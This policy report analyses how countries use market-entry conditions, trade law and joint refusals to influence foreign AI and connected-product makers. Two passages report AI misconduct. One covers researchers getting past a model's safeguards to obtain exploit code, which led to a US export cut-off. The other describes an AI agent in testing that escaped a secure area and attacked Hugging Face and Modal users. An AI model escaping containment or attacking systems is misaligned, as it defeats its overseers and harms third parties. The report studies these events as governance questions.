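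Some of this pressure worked. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Another ITIF (2026) commentary notes that South Korea's trade deal commits it not to discriminate against American companies in digital policy. Seoul later approved Google's map export. These disputes concerned taxes, competition rules, platforms and market access. None of the threats targeted a rule against AI accidents or catastrophic misuse, so nobody knows whether Washington would fight such a rule as hard, though the summer 2025 wording is broad enough to cover it. A host would be in a stronger position if its rule applied equally to Chinese and American models.

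### Withholding, local versions, partners and new owners

A maker can also hold back part of its product. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would keep Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, off iPhones in the EU for the time being, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The features arrived about nine months later. European Macs, which the act did not cover, had them by late October 2024, so the law was probably a real obstacle. The delay cost Apple little, since Europeans could still buy its phones.

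In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming open-weight models that handle images in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The licence it published that September excluded people and companies based there, although Europeans could use products that others had built with the models. Since anyone can copy the files, the exclusion mainly affected companies that obeyed the licence. Withholding a product puts pressure on a host government because its own businesses begin to complain about the rules. An official should expect a maker to do this when the host market is too valuable to abandon but the maker can delay entering it.

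Makers have also offered local versions of their systems, as Tesla did in Europe, and taken on local partners, as foreign carmakers have to do in China. The largest concession is a change of ownership. In January 2026 the Chinese company ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a new company and kept just under 20 percent of it, after Congress passed a law to ban the app unless ByteDance gave up control. Few hosts have a market large enough to obtain that. A change of ownership also doesn't change how a system makes decisions, so it would do little for a host worried about accidents.

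### The June 2026 cut-off

A host that bargains with a maker also has to consider the maker's own government. In June 2026 the United States cut foreigners off from two American AI models, although no host country had provoked this.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

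The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the controls followed within two hours of the refusal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

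The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence for any foreign person anywhere to use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to the Harvard Law Review, outsiders had to rely on the company's description of the order until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

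Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department based the order on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that remote use of software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

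Allied governments lost access at the same time as rivals, days before a G7 summit in France. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, objected that Washington had no ally it could trust more than Europe. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron explored with other leaders and AI executives the option of access through approved partners. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos. Anthropic restored that model first to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

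The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for tests.

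Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. If so, the cut-off kept almost no capability from attackers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so other laboratories can check. The quick reversal is consistent with Anthropic's account, but also with the government having obtained the repair it wanted.

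Washington got a worldwide change in 18 days because its order stopped all sales of both models, whereas a host with 1 percent of sales could have stopped only that 1 percent. Foreign users received the stricter filter too, although their governments had no say in its design. A home government can also prevent a maker from satisfying a host. A host might reasonably ask to test a model before its release, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the American framework for reviewing new models was still unpublished in October and that it was unclear whether it allowed developers to share models with foreign governments. If it does not, a developer would have to break its own country's law to comply, and no market share would make up for that. XAG raised a similar problem under Chinese law when the FCC questioned it about its drones.

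A cut-off also harms the supplier country. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) count two models among the market's responses to the Fable order: a Chinese open-weight model released the next day and a Japanese model advertised as free of export-control risk. The Chinese model must have been ready before the order, so at most its marketing was a response. They also report that Chinese open-weight models reached about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Their share was under 2 percent in late 2024, and much of the rise must have come before the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski's example of satellite navigation is a better guide. Europe built Galileo, at great expense and despite decades of alliance, merely because the United States could deny it GPS. Importers may respond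 to the Fable order by building their own alternatives, and a host with its own fallback could then refuse a foreign model with less harm to itself.

### The arithmetic against the record

| Maker and host | What the maker did | Where the change applied |
|---|---|---|
| Google, South Korea | Complied on images and coordinates, never built the data centre | Places in Korea |
| OpenAI, Italy | Complied within a month | Partly Italy, partly all of Europe |
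| DeepSeek, South Korea | Complied in about ten weeks | South Korea |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Withdrew its app from the stores | Nowhere |
| Tesla, Europe | Changed the name and the speed settings | Europe |
| xAI, Indonesia and Malaysia | Restricted sexual images | One limit worldwide, another only where the images are illegal |
| Apple, EU | Delayed its AI features on iPhones | EU |
| Polestar, United States | Offered audits and data controls, but officials refused it | Nowhere |
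| Anthropic, United States (supplier country) | Switched off both models, then added a filter | Worldwide |

Most of these cases fit the arithmetic, since makers accepted conditions that were easy to meet and kept the changes local where they could. Grok's photo-editing limit is the only worldwide change on the list that followed action by host countries, and many governments were pressing X at the time. X probably also gained little from the feature, so it lost little by restricting photo editing everywhere. There is no sign that any host has changed how a developer trains its main model.

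Precedent may explain why DeepSeek replied differently to Italy and South Korea, though the two markets are of similar size. Italy was applying a law that binds all 27 EU states, while Korean law applied only in Korea. If DeepSeek had accepted that the EU law covered it, every other EU regulator could have made the same demands.

This calculation does not apply to Polestar, because officials refused the company even after it offered to comply. The United States therefore gave up whatever leverage it had over Polestar's data security. An official who wants a maker to change has to decide beforehand which changes would be enough, and then admit the maker if it makes them.

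The table is also limited to cases that became public. Makers that quietly met a condition, or that read a small country's rules and never launched there, rarely make the news. A small host should therefore expect more makers to stay away without saying so than the table suggests.

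## Telling a safety measure from protectionism

The United States refused Polestar after the company had offered audits and data controls, and it has published no reason. Outsiders cannot know what officials had in mind in such a case, but they can examine how the measure works. Seven questions help:

- Does the measure name a hazard or a country? A rule against hidden remote access covers every maker. A rule against one country's makers leaves the same access open in everyone else's products.
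- Would the host bar a domestic product with the same capability? If not, officials should be able to explain what makes the foreign one more dangerous.
- Can a maker get in by removing the hazard, and has any done so? A route that nobody has managed to use may exist only on paper.
- Have officials published their evidence?
- Do exceptions follow risk? Exempting a product that inspectors have examined fits a safety aim. Exempting one because its maker promises to build a factory does not.
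- Do officials treat units already in use consistently? If new units are too dangerous to sell, older ones with the same flaw are dangerous too, though withdrawing them may do more harm than leaving them.
- Who gains? A gain for local firms proves little, but it shows where pressure on officials may have come from.

| | Korean map rules | Dutch approval of Tesla | US drone listing | US vehicle rule | India's camera tests | Grok blocks |
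|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard or country? | Hazard | Hazard | Every foreign country | China and Russia | Hazard, with China in mind | Hazard |
| Same capability barred at home? | Use no, export yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Way in, and has anyone used it? | Yes, Google | Yes, Tesla and Ford | Narrow, and closed to DJI and Autel | Yes, Volvo but not Polestar | Yes, but slow | Yes, within weeks |
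| Evidence published? | Conditions and compliance checks | Summary only | Reasons, but no tests | General reasons, but no individual decisions | Test requirements | Anyone could see the images |
| Exceptions follow risk? | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Impossible to tell | No general exception | None needed |
| Units in use | Old images covered too | Approval tied to a software version | Owners keep them | Owners keep them | Tests apply only before sale | Every user blocked |
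| Who gains? | Korean map firms, then TMAP | Tesla | American drone makers | American carmakers, non-Chinese suppliers | Possibly Indian makers | People in the pictures |

### Cells that need explaining

The Korean rule looks protectionist because Naver and Kakao already use maps as detailed as the ones Google wanted. But the law restricts exports by any company, and a company with its servers in Korea is subject to Korean courts. Seoul's demand for a data centre, which it eventually dropped, had less to do with security.

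India's tests apply equally to Indian and foreign cameras, yet only one of the first 35 applications to finish testing came from a foreign company. Whether that is suspicious depends on what share of applications came from abroad. One in 35 would be alarming if foreign firms had filed half of the applications, but about what chance would produce if they had filed one in twenty. India could settle this by publishing waiting times for domestic and foreign applicants.

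A government that refuses a product on secret evidence may be protecting a local rival. The Dutch authority approved Tesla's product on secret evidence, so critics have no reason to suspect protectionism, but the examination may have been too lenient. Publishing the evidence would help in both cases.

The American vehicle rule lets American cars keep the same kind of remote link that it forbids Chinese companies to supply. This is defensible because the hazard is an order from Beijing, which General Motors does not have to obey. The same defence does not work for the drone listing, because a French drone maker does not have to obey Beijing either.

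The FCC does allow a few foreign drones. Global Trade Alert's *FCC exempts specified routers and uncrewed aircraft system from Covered List* (2026) records that in April the FCC exempted one specified foreign drone until the end of the year. But conditional approval requires a plan to move production to the United States, and that requirement has little to do with risk. The law firm Steptoe, in *The FCC's Covered List*, advises makers to begin any such move while they prepare their application.

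The United States has since added tariffs on drones and drone parts under Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to immediately repeal Section 232 tariffs on drones, parts* (2026), the rates differ between trading partners. A tariff makes a drone more expensive but does not change its camera, radio or maker, so it does not address the risk of spying. It does serve the government's other stated aim of having American factories that could supply the country in a war.

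An official should usually give the most weight to whether a foreign maker can enter the market by removing the hazard, because a measure meant to protect local firms would fail if foreign makers could easily meet its terms. The Grok blocks look like safety measures by this test, since Indonesia and Malaysia ended them after X made commitments. There was also no obvious local rival to protect.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

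Few safety rules benefit only the people they protect. In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking on the Sabbath is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they have no legal competition on Sundays. The Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason for the law. The bootleggers keep supporting it when public interest fades because they profit from it. Yandle thought rules with both kinds of supporter were the most likely to last.

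The theory is most useful for explaining the form a rule takes. In the late 1970s the United States required new coal-fired power stations to remove a fixed share of the sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air. Mining interests in the eastern states, where the coal is high in sulphur, wanted to stop power companies from buying cleaner western coal. The pollution was a real hazard, but commercial interests helped make the rule an expensive way to reduce it.

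The American vehicle rule attracted both kinds of supporter from the start. King & Spalding's *Biden Administration Initiates Inquiry Targeting "Connected Vehicles"* (2024) reports that when President Biden opened the inquiry in February 2024, he warned about security and also said that "China is determined to dominate the future of the auto market". SAFE (2024), an American energy security group, applauded the inquiry in a comment that also urged the country to keep or regain its lead in the car industry. These statements show that supporters had commercial hopes, but not that the security reasons were false.

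Higher prices alone don't show that a rule is protectionist, because a sincere security measure could also raise them. Michael Barnard, in CleanTechnica's *Weeds Of Protectionism*, argues that the US rule on connected cars will leave Americans with more expensive and less capable cars, and he may be right. But he also expects Tesla, Stellantis and General Motors to bear heavy compliance costs, which would be surprising if the rule were written to benefit them. A better sign of commercial influence is a provision that the security hazard does not explain. A possible example is the broader ban on Chinese-controlled carmakers, which cannot sell connected cars in the US even if the software and radios are American. Officials can defend this ban on the grounds that the Chinese government might order a carmaker to tamper with its cars, but it is also the part of the rule that established carmakers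 would want most.

Almost every safety measure benefits some business, so the existence of a beneficiary does little to show that a measure is protectionist. An official can learn more by asking whether a narrower rule would have reduced the hazard as much, and who would have objected to that rule.

### The case for judging by origin

Remote updates are the best argument that an origin-based rule can be sound security policy. Tests cover only the version in the laboratory, and a maker's promise is little protection if its government can legally compel it to send a harmful update. The risk then depends on where the company is based and who controls it. A rule based on the company's conduct would apply only after it had sent the harmful update.

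Opponents can reply that this argument justifies much less than governments have claimed. It supports restricting makers that a hostile government can compel, as the American vehicle rule does, but not banning all foreign drones. Where a system is assembled is also a poor guide to who writes its updates, as India's experience with Chinese drone parts showed.

A host can also restrict the update channel rather than the maker, but a local operator may be unable to inspect what it approves, as Ruter's encrypted bus updates show. The host could require makers to hand over readable code as a condition of entry, though some would refuse.

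The argument from updates is also hard to reconcile with letting owners keep the machines they have, because a drone or car already in use can receive a harmful update as easily as a new one. Keeping new models out does limit how many there will be in a few years, which is a fair reason to start with new sales. But a government that relies on the argument from updates should also plan for the machines already in use, such as by putting their updates under local control or banning them near sensitive sites.

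The safety argument for restricting a foreign system holds under three conditions: the supplier's government is hostile and can compel the maker, many units depend on the same maker, and nobody in the host country can check the updates. Chinese-made cars in the United States would probably meet all three if Americans bought them in large numbers. Drones from allied countries do not meet the first.

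### Product rules at the World Trade Organization

Some of the seven questions resemble tests in trade law. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) governs mandatory product rules in the WTO's 166 member economies. Under Article 2.1, a member must treat imported products no less favourably than similar products made domestically or in any other country. Under Article 2.2, a product rule may restrict trade no more than is "necessary" for a legitimate aim, taking into account the harm that could follow if the aim were not met. The article lists national security and human safety among the legitimate aims.

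To show that a measure is not "necessary", a complaining country normally has to identify an alternative that restricts trade less, achieves the aim equally well and is reasonably available to the host. Against the drone listing, a complainant could propose a ban limited to makers that a hostile government can compel. That ban would protect Americans from spying about as well as the present listing does, so it would be hard to justify including French and Japanese drones as a protection against spying. Including them would be easier to justify as preparation for war, because a ban limited to Chinese drones would do less to bring factories to America.

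A dispute over cigarettes shows that a rule can have a genuine safety aim and still discriminate. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes to discourage young people from smoking. The ban covered clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol ones, which were mostly American. A WTO panel rejected Indonesia's claim that the ban was more restrictive than necessary. But in 2012 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal, ruled that the United States had breached Article 2.1, because the exempted menthol cigarettes also make smoking easier to start.

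The TBT Agreement covers only some of the measures in the table, because it applies only to rules that set out what goods must be like. A ban that depends only on who owns the supplier may fall outside it and come under the WTO's general rules on import bans and equal treatment. Online maps and chatbots are mostly services, which have a separate treaty with its own exceptions for public morals, privacy and security. Software-driven machines are hard to place in these categories. Peng's *Autonomous Vehicle Standards under the Technical Barriers to Trade Agreement* uses connected and self-driving cars as a case study in how to modernise the TBT Agreement for AI.

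### The security exception

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, contains a security exception. It lets a state take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade in arms, trade in other goods meant to supply a military establishment, and "time of war or other emergency in international relations" (reproduced in a course reader, Jean Monnet Program, 2025).

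For decades no panel had to interpret these words. Then Ukraine complained that since January 2016 Russia had stopped it from sending goods by road or rail across their border to Kazakhstan. In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), Russia argued that the panel had no power to judge the matter once Russia had invoked Article XXI. The panel disagreed and reasoned in three steps:

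1. Whether there is a war or other emergency is a question of fact that a panel can decide. An emergency means something like armed conflict, open or latent, or serious tension or instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not count.
2. The state may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more it has to explain.
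3. The state also judges what is necessary, provided the measure is not implausible as protection for those interests.

Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had clearly been an emergency since 2014. A case note on *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* calls it unusual for a WTO panel to find no breach at all. But the panel rejected Russia's argument that states alone decide whether the security exception applies. *Separating the Political from the Economic* points out that the panel's reading lets later panels examine possible abuses.

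The United States lost under this reading in December 2022, when WTO panels ruled against the tariffs that President Trump had imposed on steel and aluminium in 2018. It had argued that imports were weakening an industry on which national security depended. The panels found no war or other emergency, according to AIST's *WTO Rejects Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*. Two of the complainants, Norway and Türkiye, are American allies in NATO. The US Trade Representative's office (2022) rejected the ruling and repeated its view that the WTO cannot review questions of national security, and the Biden administration kept the tariffs.

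By these standards the vehicle rule would have a better chance than the steel tariffs. The United States could cite Chinese malware in its infrastructure as a sign of serious tension, and a rule about remote links is a plausible protection against sabotage. A panel might still decide that relations with China are not an emergency. The drone listing would be harder to defend for products from allies such as France, since the United States has no emergency in its relations with them. It could defend the listing of military drones under the clause about supplying armed forces, but that clause would be harder to apply to crop sprayers and wedding camera drones. It is also unsettled whether the GATT exception can excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement.

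### Delay as a form of refusal

A host can also keep a new technology out by never finishing its approval. In the leading case, the European Communities, the EU's trade arm at the time, approved no new genetically modified crops between June 1999 and August 2003. There was no formal ban, but five member states, the European Commission or both had blocked each pending application, according to InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained.

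In 2006 the panel found that this moratorium had caused undue delay, in breach of the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement). It found the same for 24 of the 27 products in dispute, as the US Trade Representative's office explains in *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium* notes that the ruling left the EU free to assess risks before approving seeds. The EU had breached the agreement by not completing its assessments.

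The SPS Agreement lets a state provisionally restrict a product when scientific evidence is insufficient, but the state must look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Several European countries had banned crops that the EU had already approved, and the panel held that they could not use this precautionary clause because there was enough evidence for a proper risk assessment. The panel declined to settle whether the precautionary principle, the idea that states may act against serious dangers before the science is certain, is a general rule of international law.

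*Prior Approval Systems and the Substance – Procedure Dichotomy* (Journal of World Trade) argues that Europe had in effect banned all biotech products and that the panel wrongly treated this as a mere delay. The objection is a good one, because the panel avoided the harder question of how long a state may exclude a new technology that it does not yet understand. The ruling therefore offers little guidance to a host that wants to keep out an AI system for that reason, beyond the need to show that it is investigating.

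The SPS Agreement does not apply to cars, cameras or drones. But the TBT Agreement requires hosts to complete product checks as quickly as possible and to process foreign applications in an order no less favourable than domestic ones. India could face a complaint under that rule over its camera queue if foreign makers waited longer than Indian ones. Section 1709 more closely resembles the European moratorium, because American officials could shut out DJI by not acting.

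### Rulings without appeals

These rulings have had little practical effect on the United States. A panel report binds the parties only once WTO members adopt it, and an appeal stops adoption. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new judges. A government that loses can therefore appeal to a tribunal with no judges, which leaves the case unresolved and prevents the winner from getting the WTO's permission to retaliate. The United States did this with the steel rulings, which put them on hold indefinitely, according to the law firm Wiley.

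In its yearly report on American compliance, *2025年美国履行世贸组织规则义务情况报告*, China's Ministry of Commerce (2025) counts 88 American vetoes of proposals to start filling the vacant posts on the WTO's Appellate Body by June 2025, when 130 members supported the proposals. It also counts nine panel rulings that the United States had appealed to the body while it could not hear cases, more than any other member. In February 2026 the United States appealed another ruling this way, on clean-energy tax credits, in a case that China had brought, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). In August 2023 a panel ruled against China's retaliation for the American steel tariffs (CSIS, *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*), and China appealed in the same way the next month.

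The gap affects only some pairs of countries. The EU, China, Japan and several others have agreed to use arbitration in place of appeals in their disputes with each other. A Chinese complaint against an EU restriction could therefore end in a binding decision, but one against the United States or India, which have not joined, could not. Under the old system, the prospect of a ruling gave hosts a reason to design measures carefully. A complainant against a host outside the arbitration group must now rely mainly on bad publicity and its own trade power. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, considers this reliance harmful to developing countries.

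### What China has raised

China has objected to the American measures largely through press statements from its commerce ministry. In December 2025 the ministry demanded the withdrawal of the drone listing, China Daily reported. Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026) reports that the ministry also called the listing of robots and power inverters discriminatory. Against the drone tariffs, it argued that Chinese drones in America mostly do civilian work such as farming, filming and inspecting equipment. That is a weak reply to the fear of spying, because a drone that inspects a power station films what a saboteur would want to see. The complaint that tariff rates differ between countries is stronger, because equal treatment of trading partners is a basic WTO rule.

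At the WTO in April 2023, China criticised American security measures more generally, objecting to "disruptive and restrictive measures in the name of national security" and to American efforts to enlist Japan and the Netherlands in export restrictions (Kanth, 2023, *China strongly criticizes US over its use of national security measures*). China is not publicly known to have filed a formal WTO dispute over the vehicle rule or the drone listing. Members raised nine new trade concerns at the WTO's Goods Council meeting in May 2026, and the only one about the United States was its Section 301 investigations and tariffs. The others included the EU's proposed Cybersecurity Act, with its powers against high-risk suppliers (Freight News, 2026, *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting*).

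China may have held back because the United States would probably appeal any ruling against it. China also has an interest in a broad security exception, which it might need to defend its own rules on foreign mapping and foreign cars. Winning a case against the vehicle rule would do little for Chinese carmakers while American tariffs on their cars remain high.

Committee meetings can be useful even without a ruling, because governments have to answer questions about their measures in front of other members. In the year to October 2025, members discussed 201 concerns in the TBT Committee, according to the WTO's *Overview of Developments in the International Trading Environment* (2025). Freight News reports that members have described 108 concerns as wholly or partly resolved, about half of those the WTO counted. The figure does not show how many involved security, where governments are least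 willing to explain themselves. A host will find these meetings much easier if it has already published the hazard, its evidence and how foreign makers can enter the market.

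## Joint entry conditions as an AI safety tool

Governments that jointly refuse an AI model put more of the developer's profit at risk than any of them could alone. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to coordinate such refusals, and they disagree about whether importing countries should use their joint bargaining power to make AI safer or to secure their own access to it.

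### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, set out the most complete plan. It covers civilian AI models capable enough to endanger public safety and leaves military systems aside. It would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards and found an International AI Organization (IAIO).
2. Each member regulates its own developers. In one version, developers need a licence to train any model with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a tenth of the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Large data centres need one too.
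3. The IAIO certifies countries, not companies. It checks that a country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. If a country cannot afford its own inspectors, the IAIO can monitor firms on its behalf.
4. Members refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.
5. Members must write these restrictions into their own law to keep their certificates.

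The last step deals with free-riding. Each member would normally prefer to leave the burden of refusing to others, but once every member's law requires refusal, a member has to make an effort to stop enforcing it. Trager and colleagues admit that this strict version needs more political will at the start and could collapse if one key market left.

Another advantage of certifying countries is that a developer shows its training methods to its home regulator and not to foreign inspectors, who might pass them to competitors. The home regulator can also supervise the training itself, which no test at the border can do.

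Trager and colleagues borrowed the idea from aviation, shipping and finance. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines. If American officials find that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, they can bar all its airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related policies. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists countries with weak defences against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, though Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell how much laundering this prevented.

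The comparison with aviation has a serious weakness. The largest markets enforce the aviation rules, and a country that risks exclusion usually needs those markets more than they need it. With AI, the importers might have to exclude the United States or China, where most of the strongest models come from. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation. Their plan also assumes that countries with leading developers will license them at home, but the United States has no federal licensing system for AI training.

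Step 4 would also be hard to enforce. Trager and colleagues want import standards to cover any AI involved in developing a product. Customs officers cannot tell from a finished car which model helped write its software, so they would have to rely on the maker's declarations, as the American vehicle rule does. Because so many companies now use AI to write code, the ban could affect a large part of world trade. Members would do better to begin with AI services and autonomous AI agents.

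*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start it. A joint standard would also help members defend a refusal under trade law, since the TBT Agreement favours rules based on international standards. Scholars still cite the plan, for example in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, but nobody has founded an IAIO.

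### Middle powers as certifiers and buyers

More recent proposals give the main role to middle powers, countries with some economic and diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that South Korea, Singapore and India could act as certifiers between the United States and China. Because even developers cannot fully explain their models, and neither great power can verify the other's claims, trust shifts to whoever runs credible tests and audits. Tran compares this to medicine, where regulators judge drugs by trials and later monitoring without fully understanding how each drug works.

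This could work well for certificates that third countries accept. But Tran also describes delay and hedging as ways these states gain influence. A state that benefits from keeping its options open may be a good certifier but would be an unreliable partner in a joint refusal.

Other authors want middle powers to pool their leverage, mostly to gain access to AI. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that allies use their combined control of bottlenecks in the AI supply chain to bargain for access to frontier models. Forethought, a research group, argues that middle powers should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies, since a bigger market also benefits developers. A government bargaining for access will find it hard to threaten refusal. It can still ask for a safety test as part of the deal, but the developer will know how much the government wants the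 model.

The safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have made the most far-reaching proposal, an agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members would restrict imports of AI services from non-members and control exports of AI hardware and software to them. If a country continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population.

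The EU, Japan and Britain together would probably reach the economic threshold, but they have only about 8 percent of the world's people. The agreement would therefore need India or several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. Their governments would have to give up cheap access to AI to reduce a danger that few of them treat as urgent.

Controls on chips could reach further than import rules. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, argues that a partial coalition can be effective if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing, all of which developers need to train a model. Most importing states control none of these, though a few have some influence over the supply, such as the Netherlands through its chip-making machines.

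### Leicht's objection

Leicht (2026), in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks safety advocates should abandon such attempts. Leicht accepts that the law can separate rules on market entry from rules on development. But he argues that entry rules govern development in practice, because a developer that needs a market and cannot build a separate product for it has to change how it develops the product for everyone.

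Leicht expects Washington to reject this under either party, because no administration will let foreigners decide how American companies build AI. Any developer that finds a foreign rule burdensome can ask the US government for help. Leicht also says the attempt harms safety advocates, because American opponents dismiss their ideas as "European-style" and governments elsewhere distrust advisers who want them to use scarce leverage on a global cause. Leicht would rather have advocates help their own countries defend themselves against misuse and plan for the economic effects of AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed that countries host data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models.

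Makers have sometimes built separate products for different countries, despite the claim that they cannot. Tesla's European software differs from its American software, and X blocked some of Grok's images only where they are illegal. This weakens the charge that entry rules govern American development, but it also weakens the case that they can make AI safer worldwide, since the changes stay local. Entry conditions that require information partly avoid this problem, because other countries can use a developer's test results and accident reports even if the developer doesn't change how it trains its models.

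Leicht is probably right that Washington would resist costly conditions, given its tariff threats over digital taxes. It may object less to testing, which some of the president's supporters want. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that conservative groups, with Steve Bannon among the signatories, have asked Trump in an open letter to require safety tests before developers release frontier models. The letter is not policy, but it makes it harder to call such tests a European idea. Fortune (2026) describes two months in which the administration itself restricted and selectively released frontier models, which goes further than requiring a test before entry.

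Replying to Leicht on credibility from a Nigerian point of view, Oladimeji denies that national interest and global safety are separate. He argues that officials who understand misuse and failures of oversight can both protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations. This is a good reply where the condition protects local users. Leicht also wants middle powers to prepare for misuse, and expects them to suffer from it early. A government can honestly present a test for agents used in its hospitals as protection for its own patients, but it would have a harder time defending a condition whose only benefit was safer training in California.

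### Leverage that may work only once

Most governments do not yet see foreign AI as a potential source of catastrophe. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held on 17 June 2026, reports that debates about "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it uses, mostly concern dependence on foreign suppliers, market concentration and subordination to great powers, more than cyberattacks, biological weapons or rogue agents. Even the US order that cut off Fable 5 five days before the workshop mainly made foreign governments fear an American "kill switch", it says, although the order also drew attention to dangerous capabilities.

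The memo predicts that this will change if powerful models begin to cause harm across borders, and there have been signs of change since. In November, nine governments signed the Paris Call, a declaration that names loss of control as a risk. Several are rich countries with their own AI safety institutes, so their signatures are weak evidence of opinion in India or Brazil.

The memo also warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives. Leicht similarly argues that rules that use a consumer market to influence foreign companies work best the first time, while few politicians are paying attention, and that opponents organise sooner against each new attempt.

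The warning is more convincing for minerals or cheap energy than for customers, because a developer can buy energy elsewhere but can sell to Japanese hospitals only in Japan. Italy acted against ChatGPT and then DeepSeek under the same privacy law, and South Korea kept Google waiting through three applications before giving way. Still, importers planning a joint condition should assume that their first attempt is their best chance, and choose a demand they are willing to enforce.

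### What entry control can reach

| Hazard | What importers can do together | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a system in use on their territory | Test it, limit its access, switch it off | Stop every private user who evades the rule |
| Unknown dangerous abilities | Demand tests and publish the results | Prove that a model has no hidden objective |
| Accidents in other countries | Require reports as a condition of staying | Learn of accidents that the maker misses or conceals |
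| Unsafe training | Ask the developer for documents | Supervise it, unless the supplier country helps |
| The developer's internal use of a model | Require reports | Test or stop it |
| Theft of a model | Ask for evidence of good security | Stop thieves abroad from using a copy |
| Open-weight models already released | Test them, and keep them out of hospitals and public offices | Recall the copies |

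An incident in July 2026 shows how much entry conditions can miss. Fortune (2026) reports that an autonomous agent OpenAI was testing escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agent also tried to compromise users of another firm, Modal. Because the agent was still in internal testing, no importer could have examined it at the border. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did.

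Of the usual entry conditions, only a reporting requirement could have helped. A host country can require a developer that sells there to report serious incidents anywhere in the world, including in the developer's own laboratories. Other companies might then have been able to look for the same agent in their systems sooner.

### Ten importers and one test

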